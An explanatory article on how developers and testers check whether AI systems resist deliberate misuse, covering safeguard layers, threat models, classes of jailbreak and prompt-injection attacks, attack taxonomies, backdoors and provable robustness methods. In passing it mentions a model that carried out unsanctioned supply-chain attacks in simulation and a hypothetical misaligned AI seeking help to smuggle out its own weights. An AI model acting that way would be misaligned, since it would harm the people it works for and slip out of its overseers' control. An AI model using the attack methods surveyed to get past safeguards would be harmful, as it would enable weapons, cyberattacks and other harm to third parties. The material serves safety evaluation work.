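# Testing whether an AI system resists deliberate misuse

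## What does it mean to verify that an AI system resists misuse?

Companies that offer general-purpose AI systems publish rules about what people may not do with them, such as developing weapons, breaking into computer networks or producing sexual images of children. Some people will try to do these things anyway, and misuse testing estimates how far they would get. Developers test their own systems, and government institutes and outside specialists also test them. The results inform decisions about release, so it matters exactly what passing a test establishes.

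### What counts as misuse

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person to cause harm, against the developer's rules. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, groups risks partly by who has bad intent, if anyone does. This is a good way to distinguish misuse, where the user is the adversary, from accidents, where there is no adversary. The paper's example of an accident is an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it lacked the information that the line needed maintenance. Ordinary engineering tests are fairly effective against accidents because nobody is deliberately trying to make the system fail.

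A third party can hijack an AI assistant and make its user the victim by planting instructions in a web page or an email. The assistant reads them while doing a job for the user and follows them instead of the user's own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this as "indirect" prompt injection and reports it separately from jailbreaks, in which the user wants the harmful result and gets past the system's safeguards to obtain it.

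A model can also start harm itself, which is usually called misalignment. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through the software or suppliers it relies on) in simulations. A test that only simulates a malicious user would not check for this.

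Misuse and misalignment overlap a little. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own parameters. A misuse test also relies on an assumption about alignment, that the model behaves during testing as it will after release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption explicit as one of the claims in the full argument a hypothetical developer would need. If the assumption is false, the resistance measured in testing may be a very poor guide to the model's resistance after release.

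NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, distinguishes unauthorized access, where someone breaks in, from unauthorized use, where someone abuses access the developer granted. Misuse testing of a hosted system deals with unauthorized use, so it doesn't cover theft of the model.

### One request, followed through the system

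The tester examines the system, meaning the model and everything deployed around it, which includes filters, access rules, monitoring and enforcement. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) also include the engineering staff and the users. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a user from getting harmful help from the system. Clymer and colleagues describe a full set of safeguards for a hosted assistant, and following one harmful request through it shows how much of the resistance lies outside the model.

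Say a person with no scientific training wants help with one step of making a weapon. They first need an account. The developer checks their identity, much as a bank does, which makes it harder to come back under a new name after a ban. Their request then goes to an input classifier, a separate automated filter that rejects harmful requests and logs the incident. If the wording looks innocent enough to pass, the request reaches the model, which the developer has trained to refuse requests of this kind. If the model answers anyway, an output classifier examines the request and the answer together, and it can still block the answer before the user sees it.

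An attacker who gets one answer past all of these safeguards still needs many more. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. If the logged incidents are bad enough, a human reviews them and reports the user to the authorities. The developer also adds newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data for the model and the classifiers, every 24 hours in this example, so a technique that worked on Monday may no longer work by Wednesday.

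Testing only the model's refusals would miss most of that. It could also make the system look safer than it is, because, according to Wang and colleagues, a model that is safe by itself can become dangerous once a product connects it to tools such as code execution or payments. The layers also affect one another. OpenAI states in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it trained GPT-6 Astra to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high risk, so the same prompt can get different answers depending on who sends it.

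What an attacker can get from a model depends on the product they use to reach it. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went first to selected partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that flag prompts about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other subjects, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that many biology questions are switched to an older model, and that customers must accept 30 days of data retention.

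Nearly all of these layers disappear with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Attackers can run the model on their own computers, without a filter or an account that could be suspended. Wang and colleagues argue that a realistic test should also let the attacker retrain the model, since a few rounds of further training are generally enough to break its safeguards.

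### Verification and validation

In systems engineering, "verify" has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. NASA's guidance for engineers ties verification to the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation to "Was the right end product realized?" Engineers verify a product by gathering evidence that it meets a stated requirement, using acceptance criteria they fixed beforehand. They validate it by checking that the requirement is the right one for the product's purpose. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) also include in validation whether the finished product satisfies the customer when representative operators use it in a representative environment.

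Verifying that an AI system resists one kind of attacker doesn't show that it resists another. A developer could have excellent evidence that amateurs get no help with biological weapons, even though the likelier attacker has a doctorate in biology. NIST suggests separate profiles for a lone actor or small group with little expertise, an individual with advanced scientific training, and an organized violent group with some funding. The test tasks need validating too. Testers can't have people build a real weapon, so they substitute a harmless task that seems to require similar skills. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls for evidence, gathered with domain experts, that such a substitute is appropriate.

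Verifying an AI system differs from verifying a spacecraft in one respect. NASA runs a verification program once, so long as the design stays the same. An AI system can lose resistance without any change to its design, because attackers, unlike vacuum and vibration, search for weak points and share what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their developer keep testing for as long as the system is in use.

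### A requirement that a test can refute

"The system is safe" is not a requirement in NASA's sense because it doesn't specify an attacker, an outcome or an amount of effort. Without those details, there is no agreed way to decide whether a tester gave up too early on a failed attack, or whether a successful attack was too unrealistic to count. After its first year of testing, the AI Security Institute wrote that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

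The evidence is against calling AI systems "safe" if that means nobody can get past their safeguards. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that every system the institute had tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. The effort required had grown, though, and testers who had once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests) now needed longer. A useful safety claim therefore has to be about how much effort a bypass takes, and from whom.

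The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes how to turn an ordinary usage policy into a safeguard requirement. For example, if the policy forbids users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model, the requirement is that safeguards prevent users from being able to do so. The developer then states its assumptions and describes the attackers it has in mind, including their goals, skill, access, time and money. This description of the attackers is called the threat model.

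Here is such a requirement, adapted from the "novice actor" of Clymer and colleagues:

> A person with little or no experience in the field cannot get the hosted system to answer a fixed set of requests that covers every step of a long harmful process. The person works alone, has less than $30,000 and six months, and uses the system only through customer accounts. An answer counts if it is at least half as helpful as the one the same model gives with its safeguards off.

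The skill level and the money come from Clymer and colleagues. The six months and the pass mark of one half are illustrative, and a real developer would have to defend both. "Every step" is there because, as NIST observes, harm on a large scale often takes a whole chain of tasks, of which the model can help with only some. One leaked answer is a fault worth fixing, but it leaves this requirement standing. (Whether it ought to is a question of validation. If one of the steps is much harder than the rest, help with that step alone may be most of what the attacker lacked.)

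If even one tester stays within those limits and collects all the answers, the requirement is not met. Failure to collect them never proves that it is met. A skilled specialist who gives up after months still provides good evidence, because the requirement only concerns less skilled people, while an amateur who gives up after an afternoon provides almost none. That is why Clymer and colleagues want their red team, the people who play the attacker, to be more competent on average than the novices in the threat model, and why Shah and colleagues would give theirs extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. If a specialist succeeds, the requirement could, strictly speaking, still be met, but the developer would need a convincing reason to think that no novice could do or buy the same.

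The argument in this example relies partly on misuse taking a long time. Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if it takes more than two weeks, and they give the developer a month to respond to rising risk. They concede that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave open what to do about harms that occur before a developer can respond.

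### Safeguards off, safeguards on

Judging whether a system resists misuse requires measuring both what the model can do for a user with its safeguards off and what an attacker can get from it with them on. In Shah and colleagues' scheme, capability evaluations show whether safeguards are necessary, and attacks on the protected system show whether they are sufficient. The running requirement needs both measurements because it grades the protected model against the helpfulness of the unprotected one. If the unprotected model can't help with the process, the safeguards have nothing to withhold.

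OpenAI's reports on GPT-6 Astra contain both kinds of result, which are easy to confuse. The reports found that the model, given the right tools and access, can discover unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. That finding is about capability. It doesn't establish what a customer can extract, since OpenAI said before the launch that it would at first open the most advanced cybersecurity work only to a group of testers. The jailbreak scores in the system card fall between the two kinds. OpenAI ran those attacks against the model with its trained refusals in place but without the classifiers it uses in production, and it says that the scores measure one layer of protection.

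Attackers also have search engines, textbooks and other AI models, so neither measurement shows how much harm the system adds. Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with the system than with the tools already available. The AI Security Institute studies it by comparing how well people perform a task with AI assistance and with existing tools such as internet search. Clymer and colleagues define it as the expected damage with the protected system deployed minus the expected damage with no system deployed. They calculate expected damage by multiplying the expected number of attempts by the damage a success would do and by the chance of success averaged over how long attackers are willing to keep trying.

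Their model joins the two measurements through time. Suppose an attacker puts Q requests a day to the unprotected system, so that r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards on, the same attacker also spends E(r) days getting around them. Then:

chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days, safeguards on = chance of success after r/Q days, safeguards off

With invented numbers, an attacker who makes 300 requests at three a day needs 100 days. If evasion adds 140 days, the attacker reaches the same point on day 240. That is well past the six months in the running requirement, and many people would have quit by then. The calculation assumes that the attacker asks the same questions in the same order, and that the system affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. An attacker who takes the blocked questions to a library loses less time than the formula predicts. Clymer and colleagues admit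 that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious ones.

### Origins

Wang and colleagues note that the term "threat model" comes from cybersecurity. People who study attacks on machine learning borrowed it for their work on image classifiers. More than a decade ago, researchers found that changes too small for a human to notice could make a classifier name the wrong object in a picture. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples, and the threat model was precise: the attacker may change the image by no more than a fixed amount. That problem was still unsolved in 2025, when Wang and colleagues noted a large gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images. Developers later trained chat models to refuse malicious requests, and researchers and users looked for jailbreaks. The threat model was looser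 here, because nothing limited what an attacker could write or how long the conversation could run. Governments soon began testing too. The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, began building its testing team in November 2023. In 2024 it tested safeguards before and after release, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the systems it examined. It later drew on that work to develop a five-step process for evaluating safeguards, which begins with writing down the requirement.

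## Which kinds of attack are tested?

A threat model limits which attacks a tester has to try. Under the running requirement, the attacker has six months and ordinary customer accounts, so a long conversation with the system is within the limits and an attack that needs a stolen copy of the model isn't. It therefore makes sense to sort attacks by what the attacker controls. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025) lists four such capabilities. Query access lets an attacker send requests to the system. Resource control lets them alter documents or web pages the system will read, model control lets them change the model's parameters, and training data control lets them insert or modify some of the training examples. Most attacks on a hosted system need only query access, and they differ in what the attacker does with it.

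### Static and adaptive attacks

In a static attack, the tester sends every system the same list of prompts, fixed in advance, and counts how many obtain harmful help. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies each response and uses it to revise the next attempt, as someone who really wanted the answer would.

Static attacks let testers compare results from different rounds of testing. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that if the attacks change between two rounds, nobody can tell whether the system improved or the test got easier. They wrote the paper for MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, which have to give the same result no matter who runs them.

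But real attackers also try attacks that aren't on a fixed list. A developer who has seen the list may also have trained the system against it, in which case a good score mostly reflects that training. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find. If a system is required to withstand an attacker who has six months, failing a static test shows that it doesn't meet the requirement, but passing is only weak evidence that it does. Some testers now try to measure directly how much effort an attack takes. For example, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four leading models.

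### Attacks within a single request

The simplest attack changes the wording or framing of a request. The attacker might present it as fiction, claim special permission or tell the model to play a character without rules. NIST attributes the success of many such attacks to competing objectives. The model learns in training both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and the attacker finds a framing in which the two conflict. These attacks require no special access and very little skill, since a novice can copy someone else's jailbreak. Drawing on their work at Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than computer-generated ones.

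Testing this class exercises the model's trained refusals and, if they are left on, the safety classifiers. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons built such a test. MLCommons first sent the system 1,200 plain requests in twelve hazard categories. A program then rewrote each request in several attack styles, and MLCommons sent those versions too. An evaluator model judged each answer alongside the original request, which showed what the attacker wanted. The plain requests matter because a system that answers one has no safeguard for the attack to get past. Testers nearly always include this class, which is easy to automate and repeat.

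An attacker can also put a request in a different encoding, language or medium. Models learn to read many formats, including ciphers, rare languages and pictures of text, and their safety training may cover only some of them. NIST calls this mismatched generalization. The attacker again needs only query access. The test looks for inputs that the model can read but its safeguards don't cover, so it is useful only if the model can read the format. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it a waste of resources to try advanced encodings on a small model that can't decode them. In one of their operations, a model that accepted both text and images usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the instructions were in the image.

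Testers can build encoded attacks from the same plain requests, but the answers are harder to grade because they may also be encoded. Maple and colleagues warn that an automated judge can be accurate on average but still make systematic errors on particular kinds of attack. They withheld comparative scores in early 2026 partly for this reason.

Coverage of this class is uneven. Text encodings are a standard part of attack suites. Languages other than English get less attention. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) observe in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that most training and testing is in English. The benchmark that Goel and colleagues describe covered twelve categories of hazard for text but only five for images.

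### Attacks that build up over many requests

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker starts with messages that seem harmless and gradually moves toward the harmful request. This takes patience and some sense of how the model responds. It tests whether the model and its classifiers judge the whole conversation or only the latest message. A fixed list of prompts can't represent this very well, because a sensible third message depends on the system's second answer, so the tester needs a person or another AI model to play the attacker. Maple and colleagues leave multi-turn attacks out of their taxonomy because attacks that depend on earlier turns are hard to label and control. Red teams do use them, and Bullwinkel and colleagues describe them as highly effective against a wide range of models.

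An attacker may also split a harmful goal into parts that look innocent separately, ask about them in different sessions or from different accounts, and combine the answers. This requires enough understanding of the project to divide it up and put it back together, which a true novice may lack. The attack can succeed even if the model behaves perfectly in every session, so the test mainly evaluates the monitoring that links requests to one another. To build such a test, domain experts would divide a process (or a harmless substitute for it) into steps, testers would spread the requests over days and accounts, and the experts would grade the assembled result. The running requirement provides part of such a test, since its fixed set of requests covers every step. Standard suites generally omit this kind of attack because they grade one answer at a time.

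Automated search uses a program to look for an input that works. Goel and colleagues describe it as an optimization problem, which in simplified form is:

x* = the x in A that maximizes p(y | x)

Here y is the harmful answer the attacker wants, p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives y in response to input x, and A is the set of inputs the attacker may use. For a chat system, A contains almost anything a person could type, so no tester can search all of it.

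There are two main ways to search for an attack. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which small changes to the input most raise the probability that the model complies. An attacker without them can have one AI model propose attacks and another judge the target's answers, and repeat until an attack works. According to NIST, the second method needs only query access and no human intervention. An attack found on an open-weight model sometimes also works on a closed one, which lets the attacker do most of the searching unmonitored.

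Running the search against the live system tests the limits on use and the monitoring as well as the classifiers, because thousands of failed attempts from one account should stand out. The search is adaptive while it runs, but a tester who saves the successful prompt and replays it on other systems is using a static attack. Goel and colleagues describe this class but left it out of their benchmark.

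How much effort testers should give to automated attacks is disputed. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend trying simple techniques first, because methods that calculate changes from the parameters take a lot of computation and usually need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. This is a good argument for attacks that need the parameters, but it is much weaker for those that use an attacker model, which require neither the parameters nor much expertise.

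### Attacks through tools, accounts and retraining

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. An attacker can give it a harmful task instead of asking a harmful question, provided the product comes with suitable tools or the attacker can connect some. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, connected a jailbroken language model to ordinary speech software to produce a proof of concept for automated scams. The test covers the permissions on each tool and any checks on the agent's actions, as well as the model's refusals. Testers build a simulated environment, such as an imitation mailbox or computer network, and see whether the agent completes the task. They give more weight to its actions than to its written replies, because an agent can state an objection and carry out the task anyway. These tests are usually separate from jailbreak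 suites. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, for example, reports that the organization has a separate workstream for agents.

Attackers can also lie to the developer instead of the model. They might open new accounts after a ban, or pose as a qualified researcher to get a version with fewer restrictions. Posing as a researcher has become more useful now that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic reserve some capabilities for approved users. The attacker must be willing to invent, borrow or buy an identity, but may need no technical skill. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), an American research nonprofit's catalog of attacks on AI systems, lists accounts among the resources that attackers create, buy or steal in preparation. In a test, people would try to enroll with false details, with the developer's agreement, and record how quickly they could return after each ban.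 Published tests rarely do this. Maple and colleagues leave authentication failures out of their taxonomy because they consider them a weakness of the surrounding infrastructure.

Finally, an attacker may fine-tune the model, which means retraining it on their own examples, until it stops refusing. This takes training examples, some technical skill and either the model's parameters or a developer's service for fine-tuning a hosted model. A hosted model needs this test only if customers can fine-tune it. The test then covers how the developer screens the training examples and checks the resulting model. For an open-weight model, the test measures only how much retraining the built-in safeguards survive. The tester retrains a copy within a fixed budget and then makes the harmful requests without a jailbreak. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, note that developers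 of open models face attackers with full access and can't repair a weakness after release. A test of an open-weight model therefore misses the most obvious attack if it leaves out fine-tuning.

### Four published taxonomies

Several organizations publish lists of attacks, and a developer may cite one as evidence that its testing was thorough. The strength of this evidence depends on the purpose of the list.

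NIST AI 100-2 is voluntary guidance meant to give the machine learning and cybersecurity communities a shared set of terms. Its part on generative AI sorts attacks first by the attacker's goal. Three of the goals come from older work on computer security: making a system unavailable, making it perform wrongly, and extracting private information. For generative AI, NIST added a fourth, misuse enablement, in which the attacker deliberately gets around the owner's technical restrictions on the system's use. This goal was needed because a successful jailbreak may leave the system running normally and its private information secure, yet the jailbreak can harm someone who has never used the system.

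NIST defines the restrictions narrowly, giving the model's safety training and the developer's standing instructions to it as examples. The document names identity checks and bans as defenses, but its list of techniques for enabling misuse doesn't include ways to get around them. The list also omits splitting a goal over several sessions.

MITRE made *ATLAS* for organizations that need to defend their own AI systems. It has 16 tactics, which are stages or aims of an attack, such as reconnaissance, gaining access and stealing data. Each tactic includes more specific techniques, and jailbreaking is one of them. The catalog has grown quickly as agents have spread, and MITRE (2026) reports adding more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques in one project. Microsoft's red team uses *ATLAS* to label its findings. But most of the tactics describe an intruder attacking the organization that runs the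 AI. In ordinary misuse, the attacker is a paying customer who harms somebody else. With no network to break into, the customer may use only two or three of the 16 tactics.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation, publishes a top ten of risks for applications built on language models. The third edition, published in August 2026, is meant to help developers and security staff set priorities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Prompt injection is first and excessive agency, the risk from giving a system too much power to act, is third. The other entries range from poisoned data to misinformation. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* says that security teams use the list as a coverage checklist for red teaming. It is a poor checklist for misuse because none of the ten entries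 is specifically about a user with harmful intentions, so a company could address all of them without considering what a malicious customer could get from its product.

MLCommons had a different purpose, which was to build a benchmark. Its taxonomy puts attacks into four families according to how the attacker manipulates the prompt:

- Perturbation changes the surface of the wording and keeps the meaning.
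- Encoding abuse changes how the text is represented.
- Overt carriers openly tell the model to set its rules aside or play a role.
- Composition and ordering depends on how the attacker arranges the parts of a prompt.

In the MLCommons (2026) taxonomy, every attack must fit exactly one category at the lowest level, so that different testers label it the same way. MLCommons describes the taxonomy as groundwork, not a benchmark release.

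The taxonomy gains this precision by leaving out attacks spread over a conversation, other languages, fine-tuning, weaknesses in infrastructure and instructions planted by third parties. It also leaves out prompts that combine several techniques with no dominant one, although Bullwinkel and colleagues find that the most effective attacks often combine tactics against several weaknesses in a system. Maple and colleagues acknowledge these exclusions and plan to extend the taxonomy. A score based on the current version would cover only attacks that fit into a single request: changes of wording and framing, some encodings, and prompts produced by automated search.

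Maple and colleagues criticize the NIST and OWASP lists as too coarse to build a benchmark from, because attacks that work quite differently can share a label. This criticism is fair to OWASP but less fair to NIST, whose document does separate techniques for enabling misuse by why they work. Maple and colleagues also compare their own classification and eight earlier ones against six requirements, and find that only theirs meets all six. This is unsurprising, since they wrote the requirements for their own benchmark.

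Testers have no standard list even of the ways to manipulate a prompt. MLCommons used three classes in October 2025 and four families in February 2026. *Guarding the Guardrails*, which draws on a red-teaming challenge, lists seven, including persuasion and cognitive overload. A claim to have covered "all known jailbreak types" therefore means little unless the tester names the list and its version.

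### When prompt injection, poisoning and theft become misuse

The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" overlap in the literature. Goel and colleagues follow draft wording for an international standard, in which prompt injection is the general term and jailbreaking is the kind that users write themselves. OWASP also uses "prompt injection" broadly. SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* (2026) describes it as user input that alters a model's intended behavior, with harmful content as one possible result. NIST distinguishes attacks by the attacker, who is the system's main user in a direct prompting attack and a third party in an indirect prompt injection.

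NIST's distinction is the useful one for misuse testing. An assistant hijacked by a stranger's email has broken the requirement to take orders from its user and not from strangers. It could break that requirement and still refuse every harmful request its user makes. The remedies also differ, because banning the user's account would punish the victim.

Indirect prompt injection can be used for misuse in two situations. The user may plant the injected text themselves, to deliver a jailbreak that the filters on typed messages would catch. Or an outsider may take over someone else's agent and use it against another victim, which gives the outsider a capable system without an account. A threat model that includes either situation must give the attacker resource control as well as query access.

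Data poisoning means tampering with the material a model learns from. Requirements for the security of training data and suppliers normally cover it, but it becomes a misuse problem when the attacker uses it to install a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behavior. NIST notes that such a trigger can work as a universal jailbreak. Ordinary jailbreak tests are unlikely to find one, because the testers don't know the trigger and the model behaves normally without it. Researchers have found backdoors that survive later safety training, so a developer who builds on another company's model can inherit one.

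Stealing a model is unauthorized access, so it comes under computer security. But someone who has the stolen parameters is in the same position as a person who downloaded an open-weight model. NIST also describes a slower method called model extraction, in which the attacker learns about a model from its answers to many queries. Researchers have recovered some internal details of commercial models this way, though not a complete copy. NIST says extraction is often a step toward other attacks, because knowing a model's internals makes stronger attacks possible. The resistance measured for a hosted system therefore holds only as long as its parameters stay secret.

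### Which classes testers cover least

Coverage in this table means what published taxonomies, benchmarks and red-team reports tend to include. Developers may run further tests that they don't publish.

| Attack class | Part of the system tested | Usual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and framing | Trained refusals, safety classifiers | Nearly always |
| Encoding, language or medium | Refusals and classifiers in every format the model understands | Text encodings often, other languages and images less |
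| Conversation over several turns | Refusals and classifiers applied to a whole conversation | Common in red teaming, often missing from standard suites |
| Goal split over requests, sessions or accounts | Monitoring that links requests | Rare |
| Automated search | Classifiers, limits on use, monitoring | Mostly specialist testing |
| An agent's tools and tasks | Tool permissions, checks on actions, refusals | Separate tests, still developing |
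| False identity and multiple accounts | Identity checks, approved access, bans | Rare |
| Fine-tuning | Durability of refusals, screening of training examples | Essential for open-weight models, otherwise only where customers can fine-tune |

The two classes tested least often, split goals and false identities, are hard to test. Testing them requires the real system with its monitoring and enforcement running, so an outside tester depends on the developer's cooperation. If the developer exempts the testers' accounts from bans so they can keep working, the bans go untested. A realistic attempt may also take weeks, and testers can't lawfully buy stolen identity documents as a criminal might.

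Attacks that split a harmful goal across several requests are also hard to grade. Each answer may be one the developer would let the system give a student or an engineer, so no single response counts as a failure. An expert in the field has to judge whether the answers together amount to serious help. Stricter monitoring would catch more of these attempts but also flag more students and engineers, and a test that used only attackers would not measure those false alarms.

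Part of the gap comes from how testers specialize. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional cybersecurity red teaming. All the AI papers described attacks on an AI component, and none of the cybersecurity papers did. None of the AI papers reported the scanning or conventional exploitation that cybersecurity teams do routinely. Account checks and enforcement are mostly ordinary software and office procedure, so they are easy for AI specialists to overlook. The safety argument of Clymer and colleagues depends heavily on the delay these measures impose on an attacker after each ban.

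## Can resistance to misuse be proved?

A test shows whether the attacks somebody tried worked. A mathematical proof could cover every attack of a certain kind, including ones nobody has invented yet. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) calls for formal guarantees for safety classifiers for this reason. Researchers have proved several useful things about AI systems, but nothing close to "this system resists misuse", mainly because nobody has defined harmful help mathematically.

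### What a guarantee would need

To prove that a system resists misuse, a researcher would need formal descriptions of the system, the attacks an attacker may use, and the outputs that count as harmful.

The system is difficult to describe formally, but there has been some progress. A neural network is a mathematical function, although a very large one. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), exact methods for checking such functions had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes). The accounts, bans and human reviewers around a model are harder to formalize. Attacks are easier to formalize, because a researcher can define a precise set of inputs, such as every text that adds at most 20 words to a given request, though this set may be much smaller than what a real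 attacker could type.

The main obstacle to a proof is defining harmful output. Image researchers can avoid the equivalent problem by requiring only that a small change to a picture leave the classifier's answer the same, which they can specify without defining what a cat looks like. This condition doesn't carry over well to text, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and two requests for the same thing may have no words in common. Kezins and colleagues conclude that "harmful behavior" has no natural specification as a set of texts.

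Some rules are easy to specify. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives the example of a list of banned phrases, which a program can enforce without error by searching for them. But an attacker can use other words. A rule against text that helps someone build a weapon is much closer to what a developer wants, and nobody knows how to write it so that a computer could apply it without error.

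### Certified robustness for images

A classifier has certified robustness if there is a proof that its answer stays the same for every input within some distance of a given input. Randomized smoothing, the method that Cohen and colleagues analyzed, produces such proofs for image classifiers:

1. Take an image and make many copies, adding random noise of strength σ to each.
2. Have the ordinary classifier label every copy, and let the most common label win.
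3. From the votes, calculate a cautious lower estimate, p, of the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label.
4. If p is above one half, certify that no change smaller than R can alter the winner, where R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and it grows as p approaches 1. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, then R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. For scale, a change of size 1 could alter one pixel by its full range of 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

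The method works because an attacker's small change barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so most of the votes stay the same. Cohen and colleagues identified the classifier that would be easiest to fool among all those consistent with the votes, then calculated how far the cloud could move before even that classifier's majority vote changed. The proof doesn't depend on the classifier's internals, so it applies to a network of any size.

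It takes a lot of computation, though. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Their best classifier for changes up to size 0.5 was correct and certifiably robust on 49% of the test images. For changes up to size 3, the best classifier used more noise and reached 12%. Each certificate also had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because the votes are a random sample.

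### Erase-and-check for prompts

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a certificate for prompts, which protects against an attacker who adds text to a harmful request to make a safety classifier miss it. The procedure, erase-and-check, removes pieces of the prompt and runs the classifier on what is left. If the classifier flags any version, the procedure rejects the prompt.

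Suppose the classifier recognizes a harmful request, P, which is 10 tokens long. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads.) An attacker appends 20 tokens of gibberish, and the classifier now labels the prompt safe. Erase-and-check runs the classifier on all 30 tokens, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20. The final version is P, which the classifier flags. This works whichever 20 tokens the attacker chose, so the proof covers every possible choice without listing them.

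The cost depends on where the attacker may add text. For this 30-token prompt, with up to 20 tokens erased, the number of classifier runs is:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Classifier runs |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 411 |
| Scattered anywhere | 1,050,777,737 |

Kumar and colleagues used a small, fast classifier on one graphics processor. Covering a single block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt, but covering only six scattered tokens took 28 seconds.

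The certificate doesn't help if the attacker rewords the request instead of adding text to it. Erasing tokens from the reworded request only produces shorter pieces of it, none of which is P, so detection depends on whether the classifier recognizes the new wording. The same is true of a translation or a cipher. A fictional story wrapped around P does count as added text, but it would usually be longer than 20 tokens.

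The classifier's mistakes also carry over to the certificate. Kumar and colleagues report certified detection of 92% with one classifier and 100% with another. These figures are the classifiers' accuracy on unaltered harmful requests. A classifier that flagged everything would also score 100%, so performance on harmless prompts matters too. When the procedure erased up to 20 tokens from the end, the two classifiers passed 97% and 98% of harmless prompts. Each extra run can produce a false positive, and the less accurate classifier got worse as the number of runs grew.

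Later certificates have similar limits. SmoothLLM, another defense, randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the responses. Its certificate holds only if an attack always fails once a set number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this is rarely true in practice, because the attack's success rate declines gradually as more characters change, and replaces the assumption with a probability of failure. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting the success rate of one family of automated attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, but its guarantee covers only prompts within a certain number of changes, and a thorough rewording can exceed any such number.

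Kezins and colleagues tried to get closer to meaning by working with a classifier's internal representation of a text, a long list of numbers. They drew a box around the representations of 10,000 toxic texts and calculated the lowest toxicity score the classifier could give any point inside. All three classifiers they tested failed, because each box contained points that the classifier would call harmless. This is weaker evidence of a flaw than it sounds, because nobody can turn such a point back into a prompt and there may be no text that produces it. The boxes also defined toxicity poorly. For the largest model, a single box contained only 23% of the toxic texts the researchers held back to check it.

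### Theorems about what filters and training can't do

Other researchers have proved that certain defenses can't be perfect. How much this matters for a real system depends on the assumptions.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider a model whose only protection is its training. They treat its behavior as a mixture of a good part and a bad part, where α is the bad part's share before anyone types a prompt. They assume that the parts write recognizably different text, so that a sentence typical of the bad part provides, on average, at least β units of evidence for it. A prompt made of such sentences shifts the model toward the bad part. To make the model behave almost as badly as the bad part, with a margin of ε, an attacker needs a prompt of this many sentences:

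(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments on Llama models that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. If log(1/α) is 20, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives about 2.4 sentences, even though the bad part starts with a share of only two in a billion. Training that made that share a thousand times smaller would add only 0.7 of a sentence.

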